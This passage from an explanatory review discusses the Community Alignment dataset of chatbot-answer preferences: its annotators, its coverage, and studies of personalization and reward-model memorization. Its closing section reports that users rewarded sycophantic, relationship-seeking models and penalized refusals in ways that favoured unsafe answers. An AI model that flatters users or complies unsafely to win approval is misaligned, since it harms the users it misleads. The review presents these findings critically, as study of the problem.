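These checks should have caught most people who clicked at random. They are less useful for learning why the others chose as they did, since an attentive person may choose an answer for reasons other than its values, as in the survey. The written explanations help by showing which features an annotator noticed, or at least thought worth mentioning. One annotator praised an answer for stressing flexibility in balancing traditional values with modern challenges. Annotators wrote their explanations in English, even when the conversation was in another language, so that the reviewers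 could check them.

### Contents and growth

The second wave added about 41,000 comparisons to the first release to make the enlarged ICLR version. The table compares both with PRISM.

| | PRISM | First release | Enlarged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 192,137 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,196 | 3,603 |
| Non-English share | 1% | 63% | 66% |
| Share with explanations of individual choices | None | 28% | 28% |
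| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | 2,559 | 2,582 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 25 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 | 67 |

The 2,582 shared prompts outnumber the 1,146 prepared ones, presumably because each translation counts separately. PRISM also asked people for comments, but generally about a whole conversation after it ended. Anthropic's widely used HH dataset is closer in size to Community Alignment, with 169,352 comparisons. However, it does not record which annotator made each choice, so researchers cannot use it to study how one person's preferences differ from another's.

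Community Alignment has enough choices per person to make such a study feasible. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, whereas each American survey respondent had only about two or three usable choices on each axis. The dataset does not label the values in each answer, so anyone who wants to place annotators on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions has to add those labels first.

Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, whereas PRISM is 99% English. The non-English data fills an obvious gap, but collecting it also took NC sampling beyond the conditions of the training test. The survey found that some models expressed different values in Hindi, so the same instruction may well produce a different range of answers in that language.

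## What the dataset shows about differences between people, and how it is used

People's choices between chatbot answers can vary in three ways. People may disagree about one set of answers, groups may differ on average, and individuals may consistently choose differently from others across many prompts. Researchers can use Community Alignment to measure all three, but each measurement relies on a different feature of the data, and each kind of variation matters to a different approach to pluralistic alignment.

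### Disagreements, groups and individuals

Researchers can measure disagreement about a set of answers only if several people judge the same set. In Community Alignment, at least ten people did this for each shared prompt. Distributional pluralism and social choice both depend on such overlapping judgments. Only first turns overlap, because annotators wrote all later prompts themselves, so at most 27% of the comparisons come from shared prompts. Ten judgments also give only a rough estimate of what a population prefers. If half of a population prefers one answer, the share among ten randomly chosen people has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 10}$, or about 16 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to pool many prompts.

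The dataset records annotators' country, age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, so researchers can measure differences between groups. Developers can use this information to steer a model towards a community, or to check how well it represents each group. Comparing countries is difficult because Llama probably generated new answers in each language, so French and Italian annotators may have chosen between different answers to the same prompt.

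Personalization requires evidence that individual differences are stable, and gathering that evidence takes many choices by the same person. Most annotators made dozens of choices, and the most active one completed 249 conversations.

Disagreement on one prompt does not show that individuals differ in a stable way. If ten annotators split six to four between a secular and a spiritual reply, it may be that six of them always prefer secular replies and four always prefer spiritual ones. Or all ten may be nearly indifferent, each picking the secular reply 60% of the time, which would leave nothing to personalize. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the same four people also choose spiritual replies to other prompts.

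### Whose preferences the dataset records

Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators in each country to resemble that country's generative AI users, rather than its whole population, in age, gender and education. They used national figures for ethnicity. The annotators they recruited differed considerably from these targets.

| Country | Annotators | Balanced subset | Men | Aged 55 or over | At most secondary education |
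|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 69% | 4% | 15% |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 56% | 8% | 17% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 55% | 12% | 8% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 56% | 9% | 16% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 50% | 8% | 7% |

The percentages describe all annotators, not the balanced subset. Half of the French annotators and 42% of the Americans had at least some graduate education, partly because crowdworkers tend to be well educated and partly because the labelling company screened everyone for some English, the language of the instructions and the written explanations. People over 55 had trouble with the annotation software and needed help by live video call, so their work was often late or incomplete.

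The balanced subset corrects some of this. Its age, gender and ethnicity shares are within 5 percentage points of the targets, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, whose shares are within 10. "Ethnicity" is used loosely here, since the categories are immigrant and non-immigrant in France, and Italian and foreign national in Italy.

The subset was not balanced by education or politics. In its American part, only 9% of people have at most a secondary education, and more than twice as many lean left (34%) as right (14.5%). Zhang and colleagues warn users not to treat the subset as fully representative. This matters for the dataset's main purpose, because the older, less educated and right-leaning people it underrepresents are probably more likely to hold traditional values.

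### What annotators prefer

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied what annotators chose in Community Alignment, a project Milli co-led, and in six other preference datasets. They turned the two answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four features from a list of 32. They used GPT-5 to put the features into words and a regression to estimate how each one changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. The study used only English conversations and excluded questions with objectively correct answers.

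The results support the claim that NC sampling changes what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment used the same wording to ask people for prompts about their values. In PRISM, the models' answers vary in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. In Community Alignment, they vary more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps instead of advice about mindset. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of NC sampling, because the datasets also used different models.

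However, annotators' choices mostly followed more practical qualities. Writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 percentage points, and a direct, relevant answer raised it by 36. Emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered it by 34 points, probably because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, since most place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

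This points to a drawback of NC sampling. A model told to represent diverse values may bring up a value nobody asked about, and annotators may reject the answer as off topic. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user wants to discuss it.

Movva and colleagues also gave each annotator a separate weight for each feature and estimated how much the weights varied beyond sampling error. Annotators differed most on format. The average weight for paragraphs over lists was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The average weight for cultural or spiritual reflections over practical details was −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, about 11% of annotators prefer such reflections.

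That is some evidence of stable differences between people, roughly along the traditional versus secular-rational axis, and it is stronger than the evidence from the survey. But annotators saw partly different prompts, which may explain some of the variation.

Preferences also differed between groups. The weight people gave to cultural or spiritual reflections varied with political orientation, and the weight they gave to traditional, cautious choices that respect authority varied with country. Movva and colleagues report the statistical significance of these differences but not their size, and in a dataset this large even small differences can be statistically significant. The country result is mostly a comparison of Americans with Indians who worked in English, because annotators elsewhere used their national language.

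### Whether a person's past choices predict the next one

Stable differences are useful for personalization only if a model can learn them from the choices available. In November 2026, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this by splitting each person's reward into a shared part and an individual part:

$$r_u = e^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

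Here $e$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and an answer. The matrix $V$ combines them into a few scores, $\bar{w}$ contains the weights that everyone shares, and $\delta_u$ contains the adjustments for user $u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same reward, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the individual adjustments contribute.

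The researchers used 200 English-language annotators with a median of 225 answer pairs each. Each choice among four answers gives up to three pairs, so 225 pairs probably represent about 75 choices. The 15,000 participants they attribute to Community Alignment were in the separate survey. The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the new method raised this by 3 percentage points. All of the gain came from the part of the method shared across annotators. Removing the individual adjustments changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points.

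Eldagla and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The adjustments still did not help when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps them small, or when they looked only at annotators with at least 200 or 250 pairs. For 60 people left out of the original training, adjustments based on five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with more pairs the difference shrank towards zero. For the same people, the shared part alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the existing reward model.

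The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. The researchers created 60 artificial users with often opposite preferences and an average of 240 pairs each. Rewards fitted to each user predicted 91% of held-out choices, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. In another test, the researchers added opposing preferences for two groups to PRISM's data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

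These controls show that about 200 pairs can be enough, but they were easier than the real task. The artificial users chose without error, and the researchers left out pairs where a user had almost no preference. Even so, the method matched only about half of these users to their own preferences. It could easily miss weaker preferences in real, inconsistent choices.

The null result also covers only English and one existing reward model. That model's representations were learned from general preference data and kept frozen, so they may contain little about the qualities on which people differ. The formula is linear, so it may not capture the preferences of someone who wants lists for travel plans but prose for consolation.

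Movva and colleagues got a small gain from personalizing only the weight on paragraphs versus lists. Using up to 16 conversations from each annotator, they improved AUC, a measure of how well a model separates chosen from rejected answers, by up to 1.1%. A single weight is much easier to estimate than a full set of adjustments, which may explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no gain.

Average accuracy also understates the benefit of personalization when most people agree. Suppose the responses differ in format in one pair out of five, and format always decides the choice in those pairs. Learning which 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs would then correct only 3.6% of all predictions (0.2 × 0.18), although it would make a big difference to those people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which uses PRISM, similarly finds stable differences in what people reward, but the estimates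 for individuals are hard to reproduce and improve rankings only slightly. The evidence suggests that individual differences exist but that those found so far are small, or hard to learn from a few dozen choices.

### What reward models memorize

Reward models can also learn features of a dataset that have little to do with people in general. For *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of the data from about 770 annotators in the balanced subset who worked in English. They included each answer pair in 20 of the training runs and left it out of the other five. They then measured how much the model relied on memorization by comparing how well it predicted the annotator's choice with and without that pair in training.

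In Community Alignment, annotator characteristics were among the strongest predictors of memorization. Most of this effect came from people with at most secondary education, whose choices the models predicted much worse when the training data left those people out. Almost all of them joined in the second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed.

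Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artefact of how the data were collected. That may be right, but the same result would appear if less educated people really wanted different answers and were too few for a model to learn what they have in common. Because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, the data can't separate these explanations. If the difference is real, a developer who removed it as an artefact would erase some of the variation that the second wave was meant to capture.

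The reward models also relied too much on simple cues when judging unfamiliar answers, favouring longer, more complex ones. They had to memorize the cases where people chose the simpler answer. This is a particular problem in Community Alignment, where Eldagla and colleagues found that picking the answer with more words would match people's choices only 50.8% of the time. Verhoeven and colleagues report a similar bias towards answers that comply with a request rather than refuse it, but their evidence comes mainly from PRISM because Community Alignment has few pairs in which one answer refuses.

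Community Alignment records which answer a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it, so the researchers estimated the strength from other annotators' choices on the same answers. They found that the models memorized clear preferences more than close ones, although the close ones are where memorization might be useful.

### PRISM and other sources of preferences

PRISM covers more countries than Community Alignment and records more about each person. Its participants described their values and wrote a short "constitution" for how AI should behave. They then rated answers to their own prompts on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Their ratings are also better evidence of which existing model people would prefer, since Community Alignment's annotators judged answers from only one model, which were deliberately varied.

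*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, tested personalization on the people who supplied the original data. It brought back 530 participants from 52 countries after two years. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one whose prompt described the participant, one trained on everyone's PRISM preferences, and one trained to adapt to each individual's preferences. People preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but individual training was only slightly better than pooled training. This agrees with Eldagla and colleagues' findings and is stronger evidence in one respect, because participants judged whole conversations with the trained models.

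Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. This is another reason to be cautious about the training test of NC sampling, which used GPT-4o in place of annotators. Its task there was simpler, though, because it applied one stated value throughout.

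Preferences can also be inferred from ordinary online behaviour. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses votes on Reddit comments to estimate what 6,919 communities prefer. When 17 language models were asked to pick a community's favourite comment from about four options, the best model was right 40% of the time. People wrote the comments, so the range of opinions does not depend on what a model writes. But the votes show what communities prefer, not individuals, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of any country's population.

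| Dataset | Who chose | Between what | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Four varied answers from one model | Learning how preferences differ |
| PRISM | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Up to four answers from 21 models | Linking preferences to personal profiles |
| PRISM-X | 530 returning PRISM participants | Conversations with four models | Testing personalized training |
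| CommunityBench | Reddit voters in 6,919 communities | Comments by other users | Testing predictions of group preferences |

### Whether a model should satisfy a preference

Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not settle which preferences a model should satisfy. Participants in PRISM-X rewarded models that were more sycophantic and tried harder to form a relationship with them. Kirk and colleagues fear this could cause long-term harm. Wu and Bodhwani likewise caution that people may engage with an answer without endorsing it.

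Movva and colleagues give a clearer example from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. Answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the winning answer was often unsafe. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these users' choices before training a reward model, the model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, with no loss on other tests.

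A choice between two answers may also fail to reflect principles that matter to the person choosing. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares the reasons annotators gave for choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2, with what PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 records and 11.5% of the PRISM records. The people and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but fairness may rarely come up when someone chooses between two emails or recipes.

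Zhang and colleagues reply that they do not want models to satisfy every preference. They describe learning diverse preferences as an intermediate step and say that personalization needs limits. This answers the charge that they confuse recording preferences with obeying them, but it leaves others to set the limits. Their dataset offers little help with that, because its prepared prompts avoid the sensitive subjects where limits matter most.

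Movva and colleagues suggest personalizing low-risk features such as format, but not politics, to avoid trapping users in echo chambers. That would be safe, but it would not help a grieving user who wants a reply that reflects their faith. Asking users directly may be better in such cases. Participants in PRISM-X were more comfortable with systems that ask for their preferences than with systems that infer them from demographics or past chats. A user's request for religious replies also gives a model better grounds for writing them than a pattern in the user's past choices does.
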